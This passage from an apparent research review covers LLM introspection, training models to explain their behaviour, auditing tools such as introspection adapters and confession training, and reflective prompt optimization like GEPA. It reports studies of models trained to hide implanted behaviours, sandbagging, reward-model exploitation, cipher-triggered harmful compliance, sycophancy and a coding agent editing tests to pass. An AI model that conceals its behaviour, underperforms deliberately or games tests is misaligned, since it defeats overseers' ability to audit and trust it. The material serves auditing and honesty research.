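Random changes of the same size produced accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing among the positions, so the models were not responding to size alone. Accuracy was also low when the experimenters wrote the concept words into the text instead of injecting them. This partly answers Singh and colleagues, because an odd word in the prompt did not have the same effect as an injection, but it is also a milder change than an instruction to be obsessed with something.

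The accuracy figures come from favorable conditions. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model, and kept the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately in preliminary trials. The answers also depended on the labels. With the digit labels shuffled, Llama reported a change in about 87% of the trials that had none.

The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions. Zou and colleagues say that a model introspects when it detects an anomaly, provided that the anomaly is internal, the model's report depends on it, and the report is more than a direct translation of it into words. Singh and colleagues require evidence that the model represents its own state as a state. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Gate heads are more selective than that rule, but their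 influence on a report does not show that they represent anything about the model itself.

The results for concepts that models failed to locate may be more useful for diagnosis. Injecting these concepts changed the gate heads' inputs only slightly less than injecting concepts the models located. The larger difference was in how well the heads' attention lined up with the changes. A model can therefore fail to report a state that is nearly as strong as one it does report, because the relevant heads read it poorly.

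### From noticing a concept to diagnosing an error

To diagnose the `randomNum` error by introspection, Gemma would have had to notice that it was treating "max" as an upper limit, recognize that this led to the wrong range, and trace the error to the parameter name. Concept injection tests only the first of these abilities, and under easier conditions, because the injected concept is unrelated to the conversation and the model is prompted to look for it.

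The concept of a maximum, by contrast, fits a discussion of a function that returns a range, so a mechanism that detects anomalies would not flag it. Many ordinary errors probably have causes like this, which fit the context and lead to errors only because of how the model used them. An accurate report of the concept would also leave the counterfactual question open, since the same concept could be active when the model gets the range right.

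Models may be unable to report much of the processing behind their answers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that models keep a limited set of representations available for reporting and flexible reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. A model could accurately report everything in that set and still miss a cause outside it. Models may also fail to mention states they could describe. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that translates activations into text and found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output.

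Models can misreport their ordinary processing, and arithmetic is a well-known example. Lindsey cites earlier Anthropic research in which a model said it had calculated a sum by the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying and adding the tens, but its activations showed that it had used another method. Like Gemini's account of reading its poem aloud, this explanation describes how people do the task.

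A model's wrong description of how it adds matters more when it gets the sum wrong. If the model attributes the error to a forgotten carry, the diagnosis is false, because it never performed that step. It might then prescribe writing out every carry next time. This could well work anyway, because writing out the steps would make the model use the schoolbook method.

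## Training models to explain themselves

A model that describes its arithmetic in schoolbook terms is repeating what people write about arithmetic. Developers can try to correct this by fine-tuning the model on true statements about itself. Finding out what is true is the hard part, because nobody can tell from a model's reply what caused its mistake. Researchers therefore run experiments. They record what the model does, edit its prompt or activations and measure the effect, or implant a behavior so they know in advance what an accurate report would say.

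A model that gives in to users could report the trait, its cause or a fix. "I often drop correct answers under pushback" describes the trait. "I changed this answer because you disagreed" names a cause, which an experimenter can check by removing the disagreement. The model could also propose an instruction to stop the behavior, but only testing that instruction can show whether it works. A model can be right about the trait and wrong about both the cause and the fix.

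### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues ran the model on each prompt and recorded a simple property of its response, such as the second character, as the correct answer. In each of the 30,000 training questions, the model had to give only that property, so it could not succeed by answering the original prompt. It also had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

The test covered the same properties as training but used six new datasets. For example, a model that had learned to predict the second character of its Wikipedia completions had to do the same for lists of animals. Before training, GPT-4o's accuracy was 32.6%, about what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Training raised it to 49.4%.

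GPT-4o and Llama each predicted itself better than the other did, and two other results suggest that they had learned more than a record of past answers. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, yet the trained models also predicted how often they would give other answers. For example, if a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character of its answer 70% of the time. On lists of animals, training cut Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Another model trained on Llama's answers had an error of 21.3 points.

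After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behavior, Binder and colleagues also changed that behavior by fine-tuning the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behavior. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of how it would complete "Near the summits of Mount" might first work out that it would write "Fuji" and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. They could not predict the sentiment of a movie review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story, any better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. The training also brought no consistent improvement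 on most other tests of self-knowledge.

Later researchers disagree about what the self-prediction advantage means. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would be a form of privileged access, but say it would only require a model to run its usual process for answering, not to represent its own internal states. In Lindsey's summary, Song and colleagues object that models predict each other better the more alike they are, and every model is most like itself. They found no advantage for self-prediction beyond this effect. Lindsey concludes that models do predict themselves better, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show explicit awareness of their processing.

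*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) notes that the models in Binder's experiments needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of introspection. Its own experiments used models without that training and controlled for how similar the models' predictions were. If similarity explains a model's advantage in predicting its own behavior, a developer could ask a very similar model about a failure instead of the one that failed.

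Self-prediction training works on newer models too. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated it, Qwen3-30B's self-prediction accuracy rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. The same training also made Llama's self-reports about demographic bias more accurate, but only because Llama's behavior became easier to predict.

### Using measurements of the model as an answer key

Li and colleagues went beyond a model's answers and trained models to describe the computations behind them. They used existing interpretability techniques to produce true answers to three kinds of question:

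- What does a pattern in the activations represent? If it is strongest on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the answer might be "city names".
- What happens if someone replaces part of the activations? The experimenters copied activations from "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the model's next word changed.
- What happens if someone removes part of the input? The experimenters removed a hint from an exam question and recorded the new answer.

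Fine-tuning then rewarded a model for reproducing the recorded result. The table shows how often each explainer's answer about Qwen3-8B was exactly right, including the new output if the output changed.

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same facts | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

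Before training, Qwen predicted only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, although the experimenters had chosen the questions so that about half the answers did change. Training closed most of that gap, and Qwen improved more than Llama did.

On the first kind of question, a close relative did as well as the model itself. A grader scored Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of its own activation patterns at 76.2 out of 100. The older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 when trained to describe the same patterns, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Llama 3.1 70B, though much larger, reached at most 74.1. This fits the objection by Song and colleagues, since similar activations helped. Similarity also reduced the amount of training data needed. With 0.8% of the data, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its final score.

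The explanations can be only as reliable as the techniques that produced the labels, and some of those labels were wrong. The questions also specified which activation pattern to describe or which hint to consider, which is much of what a diagnosis has to find. A developer with a puzzling failure usually doesn't know where to look. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against experiments whenever the stakes are high.

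Fine-tuning also changes the model, but the answer key still describes the model as it was before training. Li and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to explain the original model, but a developer who plans to deploy the fine-tuned model needs explanations of how it behaves now.

### Whether explanations keep up with behavior

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained to explain itself describes its current behavior or the behavior recorded in its training labels. Suppose a model answers A with a hint and B without it, so it is given the training label that removing the hint would change its answer. If the model's behavior drifts during training and it now answers B either way, an accurate explanation would contradict the label, because removing the hint would no longer change the answer.

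They trained Qwen3-8B on labels from its original behavior, with a penalty for changing that behavior:

loss = error in reproducing the labels + λ × change in behavior

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduced the drift but did not eliminate it, so the model's current behavior still contradicted some of its labels. In those cases, its explanations matched its current behavior rather than the labels 79% of the time when the cue was a hint on an exam question, and 82% when the cue was whether a moral dilemma was the user's own story. The figure was 63% for refusals of requests, where the cue was the user's stated role, such as fiction writer. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behavior better than the new.

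One possible reason is that the model learned to reuse the computation behind its answers when explaining them. To test this, Guo and colleagues copied activations between prompts and measured how much each change affected the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it.

The explanations also tracked deliberate changes to the model's behavior. In one experiment, the model learned to answer nonsense questions while learning to explain its answers to ordinary ones. It then explained its behavior correctly on 90.5% of the nonsense questions from training and 79.8% of new ones, although none of its training explanations were about nonsense questions. In other experiments, Guo and colleagues added ordinary training data, including warm, empathetic conversations that increase sycophancy, and the explanations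 again tracked the resulting changes in behavior.

A developer might therefore reuse an old set of labels, or even another model's. When all the labels came from Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen on only 53% of examples, Qwen's explanations still fit its own behavior better than they fit Llama's, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

These results are more encouraging than those of Blandfort and Pawar, who found that some models' descriptions lagged behind their behavior after training. But Guo and colleagues also used much narrower tasks, training and testing each model on one kind of cue. Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier training on planted cues generalized only narrowly, such as from one hint format to another, whereas training on CHIVE's more varied behaviors carried over to hints.

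### Rewarding reasoning that reveals the cause

In the experiments of Li, Guo and their colleagues, someone had to ask whether a particular cue mattered. Hase and Potts instead trained models to mention influential cues in their chain of thought without being asked. A second model, the simulator, used that reasoning to predict how the first model would answer if the prompt were different. The reward depended on whether the prediction was right.

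Training takes place in rounds. When the simulator guesses wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning to state the cue's influence more plainly, making up to ten attempts. Fine-tuning then makes the successful version more likely and the failed one less likely. Rewarding only reasoning that the model wrote unprompted took over five times as long to reach the same score. On new kinds of cue, its score leveled off at about 67%, compared with 81% when the model rewrote its reasoning.

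The score for planted cues combines two rates:

score = √(share of influential cues detected × share of other cues correctly dismissed)

On logic problems, training raised the simulator's detection rate for influential cues from 12% to 87%, while the false-alarm rate stayed below 3%. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, the final score would be √(0.87 × 0.97), or about 92%.

In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a forum user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and the prompt adds the user's opinion that it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user and called the act minor. After training, it reasoned that the act was wrong, wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective", and gave the same answer as before. Its reasoning now disclosed the user's influence, but the model was just as sycophantic. Hase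 and Potts intended this, because they reward a model for revealing what it relies on, whether or not it should rely on it.

The gain was 35 points on planted cues but only 2 points when the changed prompts were related questions, such as one asking for the least instead of the most. The reasoning improved by less than even those 2 points suggest, since on two of the four datasets the simulator did better mainly because the model's answers had become more consistent. On the other two, the benefit of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other. There was no gain on general exam questions.

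The method also worked poorly for cues against an answer, such as a hidden comment marking one option as incorrect. The score rose only from 53% to 57% for these cues, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an answer. The models had learned to admit when a cue drew them to an option, but this barely carried over to cues that put them off one.

Instead of searching for the cause of a model's behavior, researchers can train a known cause into the model. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to give randomly generated weights to the features of a choice. The models reported these weights accurately, and because the weights were random, they were hard to guess from the input. But the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing how they made each decision.

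### Introspection adapters

Auditors often don't know what behavior to ask about. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, April 2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship program, describes a way to train models to report a behavior without being asked about it specifically. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into 682 versions in eight categories, most of them with a single implanted behavior. One version always chose the cheapest home, and another introduced errors when asked to fix spelling. Since the researchers had chosen the behaviors, they knew what each model should report.

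They then trained an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and remove again. The reporting model has three parts:

reporting model = original model + weights for one behavior + shared adapter

The experimenters trained the adapter on many of these models in turn, keeping the other two parts frozen. They rewarded the combination for describing the implanted behavior when asked general questions, such as whether it had any unusual habits. The same adapter had to work for every model, so it could not succeed by memorizing one description. In a second stage, the experimenters graded the adapter's reports on models kept out of the first stage and trained it to favor accurate reports over invented ones.

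The main test used models that other researchers had trained not to reveal their behavior when questioned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) contains 56 versions of Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, including flattery, favoring Russia's interests, and writing code that only appears to solve a problem. Half the models learned the behavior from example conversations, and half from documents describing it. At first, their answers often revealed the behavior when they were asked about it. The researchers therefore used an automated system to collect these answers, had another model rewrite them to remove the admission, and trained the models to give the rewritten answers. For half the models, training also penalized the original answers.

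An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each target model and submits ten guesses about its behavior, succeeding if any guess is right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 59% with their adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that works on activations. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that needs no access to the weights, in which another model writes varied pieces of text for the target to continue. If the two setups are comparable, the adapter leads that tool by about one point.

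The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. This is a lenient standard, since an auditor would also see the incorrect descriptions. The grading was also lenient because the instructions allowed "I have issues with response length" to count as a match for a model that gives very long answers.

The reports were least complete when many traits had one underlying cause. One test model had learned to raise its score by exploiting errors in a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. It had 52 related habits that served this aim. With the adapter, it reported 16 of them, up from 2, but it never reported that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model. A developer who trained away those 16 habits could leave the other 36 and the aim behind them in place.

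A similar gap appeared in nine models fine-tuned on encrypted text, as an attacker might do. They refused harmful requests in plain English but complied when the requests were in a cipher. Another model summarized the adapter's reports into five guesses. For seven of the nine models, the guesses from at least one run identified the willingness to comply. None of the reports mentioned the cipher, so an auditor would learn that a model had a dangerous trait but would still have to find what triggered it.

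The method's main weakness is false reports. When a model has none of the behaviors from the adapter's training, the adapter still tends to make it report one of them, especially if the model is the original Llama. Shenoy and colleagues measured this problem for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. With the adapter, two sandbagging models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, but models with other hidden behaviors also did so in 15.8%.

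To see what this means for an auditor, suppose that one model in ten sandbags and that these rates apply to all of them. The chance that a single claim of sandbagging comes from a model that sandbags is:

(0.1 × 33.0) ÷ (0.1 × 33.0 + 0.9 × 15.8) = 3.3 ÷ 17.5, or about 19%

Asking many times would help, because the auditor could then compare how often the model makes such claims with how often other models do. Even the real sandbaggers often described their behavior incorrectly. In a typical answer, the model said it would get questions on current events wrong unless it received a password. That pattern came from the adapter's training set and didn't match what these models did.

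The adapter is also better at reporting newly added behaviors than ones the model already had. When Shenoy and colleagues implanted a behavior after training an adapter, the model described it in 22% to 26% of answers. When the behavior was already in the model used to train the adapter, the model described it in only 8% to 10%. Many failures that developers want to diagnose are of this second kind, and no earlier version of the model without them is available for comparison.

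Some of the information seems to be present in the models without the adapter. In a smaller model, adding one fixed set of numbers to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mostly draws out knowledge the model already has. They don't claim this is introspection in Binder's sense.

### Rewarding honesty separately

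An adapter reports on a model's general habits, whereas OpenAI's confession training, which Joglekar and colleagues published in December 2025, teaches a model to report on what it did in a particular task. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it broke any rules. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that training rewards the report for honesty, regardless of how well the model did the task.

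Suppose a coding agent edits the tests so that its broken program passes, and earns full marks. If admitting this lowered its marks, training would favor concealment. If developers reward the report separately from the task, the agent loses nothing by confessing. But it also keeps the marks it got by cheating, so the incentive to cheat remains, and developers still need to correct the reward for the task.

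The important measure is the miss rate, the share of violations that the report leaves out. *Split Personality Training* describes the miss rates as low, but they exclude violations that the model didn't report and the experimenters didn't detect by other means. A low miss rate also doesn't rule out false confessions.

Some evidence suggests that training models to admit mistakes can make them more willing to admit other things. In another method, self-report fine-tuning, researchers trained models to admit factual errors on simple questions, and the models also became more willing to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests. Like confession training, this method changes the weights the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could affect performance on that work. *Split Personality Training* avoids this risk by putting the honest reporting in an adapter that is switched off while the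 model does its main task.

Developers can use an honest confession to decide which runs to discard. But if the model admits that it edited the tests, the cause could still be an impossible task, an ambiguous instruction or a habit learned in training. A clearer prompt might fix the ambiguous instruction but not the habit. The reward for honesty doesn't train the model to distinguish these causes, because it depends on whether the model admits the edit, not on whether a proposed fix would prevent another.

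## How models rewrite their own prompts after failures

If a coding agent cheats because its instructions are ambiguous, the easiest fix is a better prompt. A developer can ask the agent to write one, but must then test whether it works. Reflective prompt optimization automates both steps. An optimizer model reads the target model's failures, describes them in words, and rewrites the target model's prompt. A program then tests the new prompt. The same model can be both optimizer and target.

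### The problem in formal terms

Let *p* be a prompt, *x* an input such as a question, and *m* the information needed to grade the output, such as an answer key. The target model's output is *f*ₚ(*x*), and a scoring function *s* gives it a grade from 0 to 1. The best prompt is:

p* = arg maxₚ E[ s(fₚ(x), m) ]

E is the average over all the cases the system will handle, and "arg max" picks the prompt with the highest average. The weights stay fixed. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds a budget of at most *B* rollouts. A rollout is one run of the system on one case, including the grading.

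Developers can't compute a prompt's average score over future cases, so they estimate it from a sample. They usually split their cases into three sets. The optimizer model may read failures from the training set. The prompt that scores best on the validation set is selected and then measured on a held-out test set.

The formula rewards only the score, so a diagnosis helps only if it leads to better prompts than other ways of proposing them.

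### Searching without a diagnosis

One way is to propose many prompts and keep the best, which doesn't require the model to explain any errors. APE, the method in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), shows a model some inputs with their correct outputs and asks for an instruction that would produce those outputs. It scores the proposed instructions, and can then ask for paraphrases of the best ones and score those too.

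APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in a test with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Averaged over the middle half of the results, APE's instructions scored 0.810 and the human ones 0.749. A search like APE's, which uses no diagnosis, can serve as a control for methods that use one.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO. At each step, an optimizer model sees earlier prompts with their scores and writes new ones, which the program scores and adds to the list. The model might detect that prompts asking for intermediate steps scored well, but OPRO doesn't ask it why any particular answer was wrong. OPRO's best prompts beat human-designed ones by up to 8% on GSM8K and up to 50% on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The method depends heavily on the optimizer model. *A Systematic Survey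 on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that smaller models have difficulty using long histories of prompts and scores.

### Asking why the prompt failed

ProTeGi, by Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, adds the diagnosis:

1. Run the current prompt on a batch of cases and collect the errors.
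2. Show a model the prompt and some of the errors, and ask what is wrong with the prompt.
3. Have the model rewrite the prompt to correct that flaw, then paraphrase the rewrites.
4. Score the candidates, keep the best few and repeat.

In the `randomNum` case, a model might write that the prompt lacks an instruction to check return values, then add one. Step 2 is a diagnosis, but the paraphrasing in step 3 and the scoring in step 4 would work without one. *Introducing MAPO* (2024), which keeps most of ProTeGi's settings, used batches of 64 cases and carried the best four prompts through six rounds. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) reports that ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by up to 31% on tasks such as detecting fake news.

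Pryzant and colleagues call the criticism a textual gradient. In ordinary training, a gradient shows which small change to each weight would reduce the error. A textual gradient is a model's suggestion about what to change, with no mathematical guarantee that it will help, so the method has to score every rewrite.

Many systems call a model several times, so a bad final answer may be due to an earlier step. *TextGrad* (2024) handles this by working backward. A model criticizes the final output, then uses that criticism and a record of how the output was produced to criticize the step before, and so on back to the first step. If a system searches for documents and then answers, "the answer names the wrong city" might lead to "the search query left out the country". Each criticism is based on the one made before it, so a wrong diagnosis of the final answer can misdirect the changes to every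 earlier step.

### How GEPA works

GEPA combines written feedback with a more careful search. It starts with a simple prompt for each step of a system, scores the system on the validation set, and then repeats this loop:

1. Choose one of the existing candidates, where a candidate is a full set of prompts for the system.
2. Choose one of its prompts to revise, taking each in turn.
3. Run the candidate on three training cases, and record the reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
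4. Give the optimizer model the current prompt and these records, and ask for a new prompt.
5. Run the new version on the same three cases, and discard it unless its average score improves.
6. Score a surviving version on the whole validation set and add it to the candidates.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest validation average.

The optimizer model diagnoses the failures in step 4, but GEPA does not require it to write a separate diagnosis. The model reads the responses and feedback, then writes instructions that include any useful facts about the task and any strategy that worked. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) splits this step in two. The model first writes an analysis of the errors and then uses it to revise the prompt, so people can inspect the diagnosis.

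Step 1 determines which prompts get further attention. Always revising the best candidate can trap the search, because it may keep polishing one strategy that has no room left to improve. GEPA instead looks for candidates that achieve the best score on at least one validation case. Here is an invented example:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
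| Candidate B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Candidate C | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

A leads on three cases and B on one, so GEPA would revise A with probability three quarters and B with probability one quarter. It would not revise C, although C's average is higher than B's, because A does better than C on every case. B may contain a lesson about case 4 that A lacks.

GEPA has an optional merge step for combining such lessons. If two candidates descend from the same ancestor and have improved different prompts, the step can build a new candidate with both sets of improved prompts.

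### A revision from the paper

One of the tests uses HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require information from more than one Wikipedia article. The system searches once with the original question, summarizes what it finds, and writes a second query to find the rest. The starting prompt for this last step is only an instruction to write a query from the question and the summary. During training, the feedback lists the relevant documents the system has not yet found.

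With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA arrived at a much longer prompt that records what went wrong as well as what to do about it:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Failure | The question asks for the population of a whole region, but the first search finds an article about one small parish. |
| Diagnosis | The first search often covers one entity, while the missing documents concern a broader or related one that the summary mentions. |
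| New instruction | Do not just paraphrase the question. Work out which broader entity is missing and search for that, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". |

The diagnosis is mostly about the task and doesn't cover what inside GPT-4.1 Mini produced the weak queries. The starting prompt didn't include the instruction that the second search should look for documents the first one missed, so the new prompt adds information any model would have needed.

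Agrawal and colleagues had Qwen3 8B optimize prompts based on its own failures, then gave those prompts to GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on six tasks by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts it had optimized for itself. Prompts based on another model's failures therefore provided about three quarters of the benefit.

A second example is PUPA, a task in which a trusted model must rewrite a user's request so that an outside model can help without learning anything private. GEPA's first successful rewrite replaced a brief instruction with a page of rules about names, dates, places and links, and the score rose from 82.3 to 91.0. Two later revisions added rules drawn from particular cases, such as describing a health program in general terms instead of giving its course code, and the score rose to 94.4 and then 94.7. One version includes a person's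 full name as an example of a name to remove. Such prompts contain details from the training cases as well as general rules.

### GEPA's results

In the version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that has a model answer each question several times and adjusts its weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely. They report that GEPA beat GRPO by 6 percentage points on average across six tasks, and by up to 19, with up to 35 times fewer attempts (rollouts). They also report that GEPA beat MIPROv2, a prompt optimizer that searches for a good combination of instructions and worked examples, by more than 10 points.

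The comparison with GRPO used Qwen3 8B. The 2025 version gives these scores on held-out tests:

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
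| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math (mixed mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

The lead over MIPROv2 exceeds 10 points only on individual tasks. On average it is 7.0 points with Qwen and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 Mini, the other model tested. The factor of 35 also comes from a single task, IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used its full allowance of 24,000. On that task, GEPA gained only 1.7 points over the starting prompt, or about five of the 294 test cases, and GRPO lost a point.

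GEPA's largest gains came on tasks where the feedback was specific. For HotpotQA and HoVer, the feedback listed the missing documents, while GRPO, which changes the model's weights, learned only from scores. The comparison therefore measures the value of both the extra information and reflecting on it. On AIME, where a single prompt covers the whole task, changing the weights worked better than rewriting the prompt.

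TextGrad is a closer comparison to GEPA because Agrawal and colleagues gave both the same scoring and feedback functions and a similar budget. However, TextGrad could not use separate feedback for each step. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it raised the average score by 6.1 points, half of GEPA's gain.

The merge step raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by another 1.1 points but lowered Qwen's by 2.5. On IFBench, the merged Qwen system scored 28.2, below the starting prompt's 36.9. That test deliberately uses kinds of instructions that appear in neither the training nor the validation set, so a prompt can score higher on validation and still make the system worse on new cases.

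### How much of the gain comes from trial and selection

The methods divide the work differently:

| Method | Diagnosis | Trial and selection |
|---|---|---|
| APE | None | Score many instructions, keep the best and paraphrase them |
| OPRO | None requested, though the model may infer what works from past scores | Score each new prompt and add it to the history |
| ProTeGi | Stated reasons for a batch of errors | Score rewrites and paraphrases, and keep the best few |
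| TextGrad | Criticism of each step, working back from the output | Test revisions of the best version so far |
| GEPA | Part of writing the new prompt | Test on three cases, score on the validation set, and revise candidates that lead on some case |

Across all the tasks, GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation, which helps choose among prompts but gives the optimizer model nothing to read. With Qwen on HotpotQA, the optimizer model wrote 64 revisions over about 6,900 rollouts, or more than 100 rollouts per revision.

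The gains also depend heavily on which candidate prompt is revised. Agrawal and colleagues varied the rule for selecting a candidate while keeping the rewriting step the same. On four tasks with Qwen, GEPA's rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best candidate and 5.1 for revising the top four. About half of the gain thus depended on the selection rule. Experiments that remove or falsify the diagnosis would be needed to show whether it produced the other half.

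The test on three cases is a weak check by itself. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each case right, a rewrite that has no effect would still beat its parent about 34% of the time. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *AdaGEPA* that a rewrite that passes this test may not beat its parent on the full validation set, because correcting three errors can leave others in place or damage behavior that was already right.

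In experiments with AdaGEPA, the choice of training cases also affected the result. AdaGEPA replaces at most one of the three cases with one that targets a known weakness of the current prompt. With the same number of rollouts, its average validation scores were higher than GEPA's on all six benchmarks. However, choosing all three cases for their difficulty and variety sped up early progress without reliably improving the final prompt. GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini, so these experiments did not test whether a model can diagnose its own failures.

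Zhou and Cheng's method collects 100 candidate prompts that each passed a small test, then runs full validation on only 20 of them. It improved on the starting prompt by up to 11.2 points. Choosing the 20 with a small neural network that predicted which candidates would do well was not consistently better than choosing them at random. A fairly crude search can find a good rewrite when there are many plausible ones to draw from.

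A search can also find a prompt that works for reasons nobody foresaw. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding it for prompts that lowered GPT-5 Mini's score without contradicting the task. It found one that mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the instructions, and accuracy on AIME fell from 76% to 10%. They learned the cause afterward by reading the responses, most of which ended with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of an answer.

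### What developers report

Developers often simplify this process by showing a model its failing prompt and asking for a better one. In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described using Claude 4 models this way to diagnose why an agent was failing and suggest improvements to its prompt.

The measurement Anthropic gave is for a related task, rewriting a tool's description. Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted much of the post on a blog, including its account of an agent that tried a flawed tool dozens of times and then rewrote the description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. This is an intervention test, and the agent had evidence from real attempts instead of relying on introspection. But the reported outcome was speed, and the passage doesn't mention a control fix. Human testers also noticed that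 the research agents preferred pages designed to rank well in search engines over more authoritative sources, and Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reported stronger evidence that used transcripts of agents at work. Engineers pasted the transcripts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which then revised the agents' tools. On held-out tests with internal versions of Slack and Asana tools, agents were more accurate with the revised tools than with those written by people. The results don't show how much of the gain came from Claude's diagnoses and how much from repeated revision and testing.

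The same post warns developers not to rely on what agents say about their problems, because what agents leave out can matter more than what they include. In one case, Claude kept adding "2025" to its web searches, which made the results worse. Anthropic lists this among the problems that records of tool use can reveal. It fixed the problem by changing the tool's description.

OpenAI calls the practice metaprompting. Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson (2025), in *GPT-5 prompting guide*, recommend giving GPT-5 the prompt, the behavior the developer wants and the behavior it produces, and asking for minimal edits to the prompt. They give no success rate for these edits, though they report that another of their recommendations, switching to a newer programming interface, raised the score on a customer service benchmark from 73.9% to 78.2%.

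OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* also calls the model skilled at metaprompting and tells developers to change one thing at a time and record the effect. In another OpenAI guide, Bush writes that careful prompt tuning, combined with evaluations and metaprompting, quickly resolves most of the recurring problems seen at hundreds of startups. That claim covers three practices together and includes no counts, so it doesn't show how much the model's own suggestions contribute.

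OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired result and leave the method to the model. It advises against carrying over every instruction written for an older model, because detailed steps that once kept a model on track can now add noise or make its answers mechanical. An instruction that fixed a failure in one model can therefore cause failures in the next, so a developer who switches models needs to retest old fixes, including by removing them.

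## Whether the diagnosis is what makes a new prompt work

When a rewritten prompt scores higher, the optimizer's diagnosis may have been correct, or one of its rewrites may have happened to suit the task. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by corrupting the information the diagnosis is based on and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. If the prompts improve just as much, the accuracy of the diagnosis probably contributed little.

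### Invented errors

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, ran an early version of this test. GPT-4 wrote prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, so it was diagnosing other models' failures. Normally it read questions that the target model had answered wrongly. For comparison, the researchers flipped Llama's recorded answers and drew "errors" from the altered record, so GPT-4 was explaining mistakes that Llama had not made.

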